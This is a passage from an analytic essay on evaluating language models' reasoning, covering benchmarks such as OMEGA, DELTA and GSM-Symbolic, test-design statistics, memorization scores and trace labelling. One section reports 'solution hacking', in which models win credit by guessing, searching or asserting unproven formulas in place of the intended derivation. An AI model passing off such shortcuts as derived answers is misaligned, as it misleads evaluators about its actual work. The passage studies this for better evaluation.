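Almost all the terms cancel, leaving t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. Its solutions, t⁵ = 8 and t⁵ = −4, both give the root x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4. This is the only real root because the left side of the original equation always increases with x. The published explanation mistakenly calls the result a quadratic in t² instead of t⁵, but this doesn't affect the answer.

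The answer format makes a failure on the test hard to interpret. The practice problems ask for a rational root, in one case as a fraction in lowest terms, but the test answer isn't rational. After 1,000 practice problems, training has rewarded only rational answers. The model could fail because it kept testing fractions, or because it had learned to finish with a fraction regardless of its working.

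Asking for the first three decimal places would give both sets a similar format, but it would also let the solver approximate the root. Ignoring the two small terms gives x ≈ 4/20 = 0.2, and one step of a standard approximation method improves this to 0.196. A tester could instead state that the root is the difference between the fifth roots of two whole numbers and ask for the sum of those numbers (8 + 4 = 12). The practice problems could ask for the numerator plus the denominator. Every answer would then be a whole number, but the solver would get a hint.

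#### Integration, grids and circles

The practice problem in Setting 5 is to integrate 4(−1(5x² + 5x − 2) + 4) − 3. The solver expands this to −20x² − 20x + 21 and integrates each term. The test problem is to integrate the product of 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴ and 1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴. The odd powers cancel, leaving 1 + x² + x⁴ + x⁶ + x⁸, but the solver can still get these five terms by expanding the product, as in practice.

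To force a change of method, the tester could give each factor 201 terms. Expanding the product would then take 40,401 small multiplications, while the pattern would still give the result immediately. The integral would have 201 terms, so the tester would ask for a single coefficient.

An ordinary method also solves the blocked grid in Setting 6. A solver can write in each cell the number of ways to reach it, which is the sum of the numbers in the cell to its left and the cell below. In the test, the first column contains only 1s and the second counts up from 1 to 10. The third is blocked except for its top cell, which gets 10, as does each cell after it along the top row to the finish. The printed practice problem has a smaller grid but more paths, 12 compared with 10, so even listing them one by one is no harder on the test.

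The chain in Setting 7 is also short enough to construct circle by circle. With 40 circles, the distance is 1,048,575 × (1 + √2). A solver can calculate this directly from the pattern but could still reach it in 40 steps, so a tester would need a much longer chain to make the step-by-step method impractical.

#### What the checks mean for the scores

A model's old method would have worked on the integration and grid problems, so sticking with it can't explain a poor result. The model might have failed to recognise that the method applied, or made mistakes in carrying it out.

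Sun and colleagues also gave the transformative problems to DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, without training them first. All four struggled with the crossing graphs and some of the polynomial problems. The familiar method fails most clearly on the printed examples from these two settings, so the results give some support to OMEGA's idea, though these settings may also contain the hardest mathematics. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how 2026 models would do.

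The printed examples may not be typical. Sun and colleagues varied the parameters from small to large, and the larger versions could require a change of method where the printed ones don't. The code and data are public, so a tester can apply the same two checks to every problem. Until someone does, the examples are a reason to be cautious about the near-zero scores, but they don't show that the whole benchmark is flawed.

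### Can reinforcement learning teach a new method?

Sun and colleagues concluded from OMEGA that reinforcement learning alone might not be enough for a model to discover new kinds of solution. A few months later, a team that included four of OMEGA's seven researchers found a case where a model seemed to do so. In their benchmark, DELTA, the model writes a program and the tester runs it on many test cases. One advantage is that the model can't have a program compute the answer, as it can when asked for the rank of a matrix, because the answer is itself a program.

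Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The DELTA team invented a written language for the factories and new puzzles, so models are very unlikely to have been trained on them. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model the team trained, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each.

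Ordinary reinforcement learning can't get started here. It works by comparing successful attempts with unsuccessful ones, and there were no successes. The researchers got around this by changing the reward partway through training:

1. They rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no programs passing every test.
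2. They switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% did.
3. Success then rose suddenly, and the trained model solved the whole family.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a term for a network abruptly starting to generalize after a long period without apparent progress. They conclude that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen skills a model already has. The result is strong evidence that training can take a model from almost certain failure to reliable success, but weaker evidence that the method was entirely new to the model. The model may already have been able to carry out all its parts and only very rarely combined them. The result is compatible with OMEGA's because the partial rewards gave the model guidance that OMEGA's training didn't.

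The approach failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model never produced a fully correct program. Instead of using partial rewards, the researchers also tried training the model on easier puzzles first. Practice at recognising patterns in the tape led to near-complete success on the sequence puzzles, but practice at treating the tape as a binary number did not, even though both kinds of practice were about equally difficult. When the researchers showed the model which tests its program had failed, it often kept its original, incorrect solution, whereas people in Luchins's experiments were not told that the long recipe had failed.

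DELTA also repeats OMEGA's three tests with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The researchers trained the model on six basic kinds of simulation and then tested it on new ones.

| Test | Programs fully correct after training |
| --- | --- |
| Basic problems, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy variants | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | Below 10% |
| Some new combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
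| Transformative problems | Near zero |

Models combined skills much more successfully than in OMEGA. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a programmer can often join two pieces of code, while combining two mathematical skills may take a new idea.

The transformative result matches OMEGA's but has a similar weakness. In these problems the ball starts in a special position, so it repeats the same path forever. A solver who notices the repetition can work out where the ball will be without simulating every bounce. But a correct simulation should also give the right position, so the practised method may not fail. Small rounding errors might build up over many bounces and make the simulation inaccurate, but then the test would measure numerical precision as well as a change of method.

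### New methods or different preferences

A score can't show whether training gave a model a new method or made it use an existing one more often. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 2025 model, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then had the original and trained versions each attempt 240 questions 16 times, and used a language model to sort the responses by solution strategy.

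The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original model, averaging 2.66 compared with 3.24. But 487 of its 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy that the original model hadn't used on that question. On one programming question, the original model compared every pair of positions in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16.

These strategies may not have been new to the model. If the original model had used a strategy 5% of the time, there would be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 attempts. The count also depends on how the language model sorted the responses.

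On several benchmarks, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better on the first attempt, but the original solved more problems when both had 1,024 attempts at each problem. This agrees with the earlier Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong research, in which training reinforced familiar patterns. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, the trained model solved 9.9% of the problems on the first attempt, up from 3.8%, and 51% within 1,024 attempts, up from 34%.

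Cheng and colleagues show with a mathematical model that both patterns are possible without any new strategies. The model represents problem-solving as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In the limiting case they analyse, training removes all but the strategies with the most support from related training problems, and those that remain keep their relative proportions.

Suppose a model facing a new problem would choose strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and only B works. If training supports A and B equally, the model stops choosing C and chooses B 60% of the time, so it does better without having learned anything new. If training supports only A, the model never chooses B and always fails.

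The second case resembles Sun and colleagues' explanation for why the model got worse at matrix rank problems, which is that practice displaced a better approach. But that explanation requires the practised strategy to fail on the new problem, and elimination works on the alternating matrix. If the printed example is typical, the model either learned something other than elimination from its practice or got worse for a reason unrelated to its choice of method.

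## Separating a change of method from a rise in difficulty

A model may solve the small version of a problem and fail the large one because the numbers are bigger, the working is longer, the mathematics is harder, or it has kept using a method that no longer works. All four lower the score, so a tester can't tell from a graph of accuracy against size which one is responsible.

### A design with four groups of problems

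A tester can rule out some of these causes by giving a model both control items and forced-change items, each at two sizes. The letter-counting problem can supply both. The control items use n − 2 c's, two a's and two t's, which gives the original problem at n = 5 and still only six cases at every larger size. The forced-change items use n − 1 copies of each letter. For both kinds of item, the answer is the last three digits of the count.

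| | n = 9 | n = 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control item | 6 cases, answer 404 | 6 cases, answer 750 |
| Forced-change item | 52 cases, answer 680 | 125,748 cases, answer 998 |

Suppose a tester writes many problems of each kind and a model gets the following scores, which are invented:

| | Small | Large | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control items | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Forced-change items | 92% | 60% | 32 points |

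The method effect is the drop on the forced-change items minus the drop on the control items, or 32 − 9 = 23 points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. Without the control items, the tester might have attributed all 32 points to the old method.

The calculation assumes that size alone would also have cost the model nine points on the forced-change items. That may be wrong even when the two kinds of problem look alike. At n = 500, the largest case in the control item has 500 × 499 × 498 × 497 ÷ 4 arrangements. A solver who keeps only the last three digits before dividing by 4 gets 0 instead of 750. The forced-change item has no such trap, so the control item may be harder in this respect, which would hide part of the effect of changing method.

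The 23 points also include any extra difficulty of the new method. To measure that, the tester can add a fifth group of large forced-change items whose prompts state the idea of subtraction. If the score rises from 60% to 85%, the model can carry out the method and had mostly failed to find it. If the score only reaches 62%, the mathematics is probably too hard for the model. MATH-Perturb has neither kind of comparison, which is why its score drops are hard to interpret.

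### Scores near 0 or 100%

Percentage points are a poor measure when one group starts near the top or bottom of the scale. A model that solves 10% of the small problems can lose at most 10 points on the large ones.

Odds avoid this limit. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, have no upper or lower limit. In the invented example, the increase in size divides the model's odds by 7.7 on the forced-change items (from 11.5 to 1.5) and by 2.1 on the control items (from 9 to about 4.3). The method effect is the ratio of these two factors, about 3.6, or 1.29 in log-odds.

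The choice of scale can create a method effect or reverse one, as two more invented examples show:

| | Control items | Forced-change items | Method effect in points | Method effect in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near the top | 98% to 92.5% | 80% to 50% | 24.5 | None (both divided by 4) |
| Near the bottom | 90% to 70% | 10% to 2% | −12 | Odds fall 1.4 times as much |

In the top row, the tester would report a large method effect if measuring in points and none if measuring in odds. In the bottom row, the model seems to have coped better in points when it had to change method, because its score was already too low to fall much further.

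Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100%, and close to those limits a single problem changes them a lot. With 50 problems, going from 48 correct to 49 roughly doubles the odds. Using log-odds also assumes that an increase in size multiplies the odds by a similar factor at every level of accuracy. A tester would do better to avoid extreme scores by choosing sizes at which the model solves most but not all of the problems. If the two scales lead to different conclusions, the data probably aren't enough to answer the question.

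### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a model solves 10 of 50 problems before some extra training and 15 of 50 afterwards, so its score rises from 20% to 30%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of the difference between two independent scores is

√(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) = 0.086, or 8.6 points.

The 10-point rise is therefore about 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a change at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, which requires a change of about two standard errors. OMEGA's transformative tests, with 20 to 50 problems each, are no bigger than this example. A tester would need about 290 problems for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 30%.

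The estimate of a method effect is even less precise, because it combines the errors of four scores. The 95% confidence interval for the invented 23-point effect runs from about 2 to 44 points with 50 problems in each group, and from about 13 to 33 with 200.

Using the same problems for both scores usually helps. If the 50 problems are the same before and after training, the tester can look only at those whose result changed. If the model newly solved five and newly failed none, and each change was equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way only one time in 16. If the model instead newly solved 12 and newly failed seven, the scores would still be 20% and 30%, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. In the four-group design, the tester can similarly generate the small and large versions of each problem from one template and compare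 them.

Repeating each problem several times also helps, but the benefit is limited. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems and an 80% chance of solving each of the others. With 50 problems and one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is 7.1 points. Ten attempts at each reduce it to 4.6, but no number of attempts can bring it below 4.2, because the chosen problems may be unusually easy or hard. Repetition is therefore most useful when both scores come from the same problems, since much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

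A model that misunderstands the story in one version of a template will probably misunderstand it in the others, so 50 versions of one template are not 50 independent problems.

### The GSM-Symbolic claim

These details mattered in a dispute over whether language models can reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates. They generated 50 new versions of each question by changing the names and numbers, and tested 25 models on these 5,000 problems. The method that solves an original question also solves its new versions, so the new versions are closer to control items than to forced-change items.

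Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models had scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

The strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Some other published figures look like clerical errors, because Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores on all but one set of new problems.

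The researchers also made the questions longer. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. The longest version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which makes it $18. Across these three levels, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and then 41.8%, while o1-preview stayed between 92% and 96%.

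Mirzadeh and colleagues pointed out that accuracy fell faster and faster while the number of steps rose steadily, and took this as support for their hypothesis. But the last clause adds a condition to check as well as another sum, so it may simply be harder than the one before it. The old method still works with an extra step, so these results can't show a failure to switch methods.

### Bigger numbers and a shaky comparison

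In an early critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the original 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average of 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that range.

They also noticed that the new numbers could be larger than the old ones. One original question describes 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and asks how many bouncy balls bring the total to 62. The answer is 14, but the template only allows answers from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original question.

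To estimate how much this matters, they measured how often two models got simple additions wrong and used those error rates to predict scores on this template. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get 82.1% of the template's questions right even if it always chose the right calculation, compared with 86.6% if the numbers stayed closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. These are predictions for one template, not test results, but they show that arithmetic errors could account for a substantial part of some models' drops.

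Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 scores on the new versions with the original score as if the original score had no error of its own. In a later version of their study, they acknowledged that the results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to the study's main point. That seems too dismissive, because a claim that scores fell depends on the fall being larger than chance would produce. The critics' preferred test also has a weakness, because it treats the original and new questions as unrelated even though each new question has an original to compare it with.

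### What the reanalysis found

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used a statistical method that keeps this pairing. They reran the test on 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights and no more than 27 billion parameters. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, an equation that gives each template its own level of difficulty and applies a single shift in log-odds to all the new versions. This shift estimates how much harder a new version is than the original question from the same template.

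To test how reliable the shift was, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. If the shift points the same way in nearly every draw, it is unlikely to depend on a few unusual templates.

The shift was significant for eight of the 20 models. Długosz and colleagues had found ten with an earlier way of fitting the equation, but they replaced it after reviewers asked for more checks. The table lists the eight. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that a new version halves the odds of a correct answer.

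| Model | Original questions | New versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for larger numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
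| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned) | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

When someone tests 20 models, on average one will show a significant difference by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's difference remained significant. But a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a drop, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions. The average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Every model answered the same questions, so the 19 lower scores aren't independent evidence, and the 100 originals may just be a little easier. Still, a small general drop seems more likely than none.

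The last column of the table comes from a second equation that also accounts for number size. Długosz and colleagues measured size by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so each extra digit adds about 1. The original toy question scores 5.1. One new version, with 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, scores 7.4. On that version, a Mistral model added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted 238 to get −80, and concluded that the question was faulty.

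The new questions contained larger numbers overall. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range didn't increase significantly, but they had looked at the number of digits in the answers and intermediate steps, not at the numbers in the questions.

Allowing for number size made the shift non-significant for four of the eight models, though this doesn't show that larger numbers explained the whole effect. Measured in log-odds, they accounted for about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini but less than a fifth for Gemma 2B, whose result was only just significant before the adjustment. The estimated effect became slightly larger for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

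The researchers also asked the eight models to write a short program for each question, so that a computer did the arithmetic. With one version of this prompt, Phi-2 scored 63% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new ones, so its drop, the largest in the study, disappeared. Arithmetic errors are a plausible explanation for the drop. However, Phi-2 left many questions blank under the original prompt but not under any other, so the prompt itself may be partly responsible.

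Some scores were also hard to reproduce. On the same 100 original questions, Gemma 2 2B scored 46% in the 2024 study and 24% in the reanalysis, perhaps because of changes to the model files or small differences in the prompt. That 22-point gap is far larger than the average drop in dispute. Długosz and colleagues included no recent or leading models, so their results correct the historical record but don't describe the models of 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly.

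### Irrelevant details in newer models

The largest drops in accuracy in the 2024 study came from adding an irrelevant detail. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on questions of this type.

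*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details for 945 questions. Accuracy fell much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then narrowed the set to the 117 questions whose added details it classified as irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

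The post concludes that the models had reasonably treated ambiguous details as meaningful. Some of its examples support this. If a reviewer later decides that three of a player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, a careful reader might well change the total. But the filter could also hide a real weakness. If language models tend to treat details as relevant when people wouldn't, GPT-5.5 would reject the questions that other models get wrong. A second model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop still wasn't significant, but neither check involved people. People would need to solve the same questions before anyone could decide whether the wording or the models were at fault.

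### Paired P and NP-complete problems

A test can also become harder because its wording hides a familiar problem. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with 12 pairs of programming problems. One problem in each pair is in P, which means a known method solves it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The other is NP-complete, and nobody knows such a method for any NP-complete problem.

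In one pair of problems, the points of a network must be coloured so that connected points never share a colour. With two colours, a program can colour one point, give its neighbours the other colour, and carry on until it finishes or finds a clash. With three colours, each neighbour has two options left, so the program generally has to search. Adding a third colour therefore makes the quick method fail, even if the network stays the same size.

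The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each problem repeatedly until four other models failed to solve it. It could remove textbook wording, invent a new setting, state limits indirectly or add true conditions that don't affect the answer. Automatic checks aimed to ensure that the correct answer and the type of problem stayed the same. Twelve further models then wrote programs for the original problems and the final rewritten versions:

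| | Original wording | Final rewritten version | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 86.0% | 56.4% | 29.6 points |
| NP-complete | 61.4% | 41.9% | 19.5 points |

This has the same layout as the four-group design but varies wording instead of size. Rewriting made the problems harder to read without changing the calculation that a correct program must perform. Faulty rewrites can't explain much of the drop, because people checked 480 of the statements and found errors in 20 (4.2%), which they removed.

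Rewriting also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of problem from 24.6 points to 14.5. Sayeedi and colleagues suggest that some of the original gap came from familiar wording. The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 4.7 on the P problems and 2.2 on the others, so the P problems' larger drop isn't just a result of their higher starting score.

A simpler explanation is that accuracy may have fallen more on the P problems because Gemini disguised them more thoroughly. They went through an average of 6.6 rounds of rewriting, compared with 5.0 for the NP-complete problems, because models kept solving them. Giving both problems in each pair the same number of rounds would show whether this explains the difference. The NP-complete figure is also puzzling. Models averaged only 35.4% across all the rewritten NP-complete statements, which is lower than their score on the final versions,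 even though those should be the hardest. Different ways of averaging might explain that.

Newer models did much better but still did worse on NP-complete problems than on P problems. Across all the rewritten statements, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the P problems and 68.4% of the NP-complete ones. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the 12 models' average on NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%, which suggests that few of the failures came from programs that were correct but too slow.

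Many of the other failures had little to do with the choice of method. Crashes made up 44.1% of the failed test cases on NP-complete problems, and nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or incomplete code. A model may have chosen a suitable method and failed while writing it out, as with the long lists of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A P problem can also be hard to program. On one pair, which involves colouring the connections in a network, models averaged 26.7% on the P version and 24.2% on the NP-complete one, probably because the quick method for the P version is difficult.

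## Finding out which method the model used

A tester who matches the control items, fixes the answer format and uses plenty of problems may still not know how a model reached its answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 998 to the letter-counting problem at n = 500. It may have worked out that only three of the 3^500 words are impossible, or it may have guessed the formula from the counts for a few small values of n.

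Scoring wrong answers as zero can also hide which method the model used. A model that finds the quick method but forgets to subtract the three words will answer 1 and score zero, the same as a model that ran out of tokens partway through the 125,748 cases.

Researchers have tried to identify the method a model used by checking whether the model still succeeds after small edits to the problem, reading its reasoning traces, altering those traces, and logging the experiments it chooses to run.

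### Consistency under small edits

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." Bob can't be telling the truth, because then Ann would be a knight who had lied. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the same kind of reasoning shows that Bob is a knight and Ann is a knave.

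The researchers' program makes edits like this one, which keep the puzzle about as difficult but change the solution. A model that remembers the old answer will then fail. They combine two numbers into a memorization score:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after the edit. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 80 after the edit, the ratio is 0.75. The score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.20, which is the share of all 100 puzzles that the model solved only in their original form.

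A low score alone doesn't show that a model reasons. A model that solves four of 100 puzzles, and still solves three of those four after the edit, scores 0.01 because it can hardly solve anything. Chance can also produce a fairly high score. If a model has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, edited or not, and its errors are independent, it scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without remembering any answers. This kind of chance can produce a score of at most 0.25, at an accuracy of 50%.

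Xie and colleagues found memorization scores well above that after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, in most cases on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people. The scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles used for training. But the models also got better at puzzles they had not trained on, including puzzles with more or fewer people. Of the training puzzles Llama 3 8B solved, it failed a smaller share after an edit as training went on, even though its memorization score rose.

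Both trends can happen at once. Suppose accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 30% to 90%, while the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after an edit falls from 80% to 50%. The score rises from 0.24 to 0.45, even though the model has become more consistent. A tester who looked only at the score would conclude that the model had got worse at reasoning.

The models did worst when the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and the memorization score of Llama 3 8B was about 0.8. The swapped puzzles require the same reasoning with the two labels exchanged, so the models probably failed because they kept the usual meaning of "knight".

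The score is limited as a test of changing method because the edits leave the original method valid. A model that applies one familiar method without error scores zero. The score can distinguish a remembered answer from a calculated one, but it can't show whether the model calculated the answer with a practised method or a new one.

### Labelling the steps in a trace

The traces are more direct evidence of the method, when a model's maker reveals them. In OMEGA, Sun and colleagues could study DeepSeek-R1's traces but not those of o3-mini and o4-mini, because OpenAI hides them. They took DeepSeek-R1's traces for the matrix-rank problems it got wrong, split them at the line breaks, and had o4-mini label each piece as a calculation, a conjecture about the answer, or something else.

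At the lowest difficulty level, about 65% of the text was calculation. By level 7 this had fallen below 40%, and conjectures had replaced much of the calculation. The remaining calculations were more often correct at higher levels. Sun and colleagues conclude that arithmetic errors don't fully explain the falling scores, and that the model tended to avoid long calculations at higher levels.

The accuracy of the remaining calculations is good evidence that the wrong answers don't come from a simple build-up of slips. The falling share of calculation is harder to interpret, because a smaller share of a longer trace can still contain more calculation. If the traces grew from 4,000 tokens to 10,000, for example, 65% of the shorter trace would be 2,600 tokens and 40% of the longer one would be 4,000. The analysis also covers only wrong answers, which are a small and possibly unusual group on the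 easiest problems but most of the responses on the hardest. Labelling the correct traces at each level would show whether the shift towards conjecture is associated with wrong answers or just with larger problems.

In about 38% of the wrong responses at the lowest level, the model reached the correct answer in its trace and then replaced it. The final score counts these responses as failures, even though the model's method had worked.

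### Right answers from shortcuts

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for the opposite case, in which a model gets credit without doing what the problem was meant to test. They call this solution hacking. Their definition asks three questions about a solution:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step, and not just a minor one?
- Does it avoid the ability that the problem was meant to test? A legitimate method that differs from the official solution doesn't count.
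- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

One of their examples resembles the letter-counting problem. A model had to find the longest round tour of 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as a known result, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038. Its solution did not show that the formula holds for larger numbers.

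Ren and colleagues' main example is less convincing. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. They count this as a hack because the model used a local search instead of the intended number theory, and because it checked only that its candidate gave the right product. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. Taking the sixth root also narrows an enormous search to a few dozen numbers, which looks like a good choice of method. Whether this solution counts as a hack depends heavily on what the grader thinks the problem was meant to test.

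To grade thousands of solutions, Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. They prompted each model to judge how the solver reached its answer and to ignore whether the answer was correct. The prompt said that an expert would be expected to derive the answer, and defined a shortcut as search, guessing, recall or assertion in place of that derivation at any essential step. Each grader worked through a list of checks without seeing the official answer, then returned a verdict, a type of shortcut and one sentence of evidence.

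The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. The table covers the two harder groups and shows how some models' scores change when only properly derived answers count.

| Model | Correct | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
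| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 comes first once flagged answers are removed. The comparison probably favors Gemini because no model judged its own work. Gemini's solutions therefore had only two graders, and both had to agree before one was flagged, while any two of three graders could flag a solution by GPT-5.5 or Kimi-K3.

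Ren and colleagues compared the panel's judgements with those of experts who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject and had labelled 300 solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time. It caught 61.2% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Because the panel missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms, the researchers describe all their rates as lower bounds.

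That doesn't follow for every model. With the same error rates, if only 10% of a model's solutions used shortcuts, the panel would flag about 21% of its solutions, 6% correctly and 15% wrongly. The 2.2% rate on easy problems shows that false alarms can be much rarer than 17%, so the panel's error rates evidently vary. The rise from easy to hard problems is too large to dismiss, but the exact rates for single models could be too high or too low.

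Checking a trace for mistakes does not reliably show which method the model used, because a search can be free of errors and still skip the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. An ordinary step checker, run on solutions with correct answers, found no fault in 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53.0% of the sound ones, mostly for small mistakes.

Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding shortcuts. In the strictest version, three models had to name their method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. Correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The researchers argue that this share should have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they had been guessing. That is plausible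 on average, but Claude Opus 4.7's share fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, so the instruction also made it decline some problems it could solve properly.

Ren and colleagues observed that shortcuts seemed to be more common when the answer was a whole number or a name than when it was a formula, perhaps because a model can easily search for and check such answers. They treat this as only suggestive. If it is right, the benchmarks in this field make guessing more attractive by asking for a single whole number, which they do so that large and small problems are comparable.

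### Giving up a method that works

Changing method does not always help. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026; a different team from OMEGA's) wrote more than 3,000 programming-contest-style problems for *AlgBench*, each of which needs one of 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 92% of the problems that need only direct methods such as exhaustive search, but 49% of those that need what the researchers call global optimization. This group includes dynamic programming, which solves a problem by building up from stored answers to smaller versions of it.

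The researchers had one language model divide the wrong responses into sections and another, o3, label the errors in each section. In problems that need global optimization, they often found what they call strategic over-shifts, in which a model started with a correct algorithm and then abandoned it. They also measured how uncertain the models were about the next token near words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", where changes of plan tend to occur. They concluded that tokens the solution needed, and that the models were nearly certain of, had triggered the premature changes.

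The labels support the first claim better than the second. Uncertainty measured near a change of plan can't show what caused the change. To find the cause, a tester would have to alter the tokens near the change and see whether the model then kept its algorithm. The labels also come only from failures, so the count leaves out any changes of plan that helped a model solve a problem. Most of the tested models, which include Gemini 3 Pro and o3, date from 2025.

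The finding still matters for test design, because a model that abandons its first idea whenever a problem looks large would do well on forced-change items and badly on control items. A tester who used only forced-change items would mistake that habit for good judgement.

### Tampering with the trace

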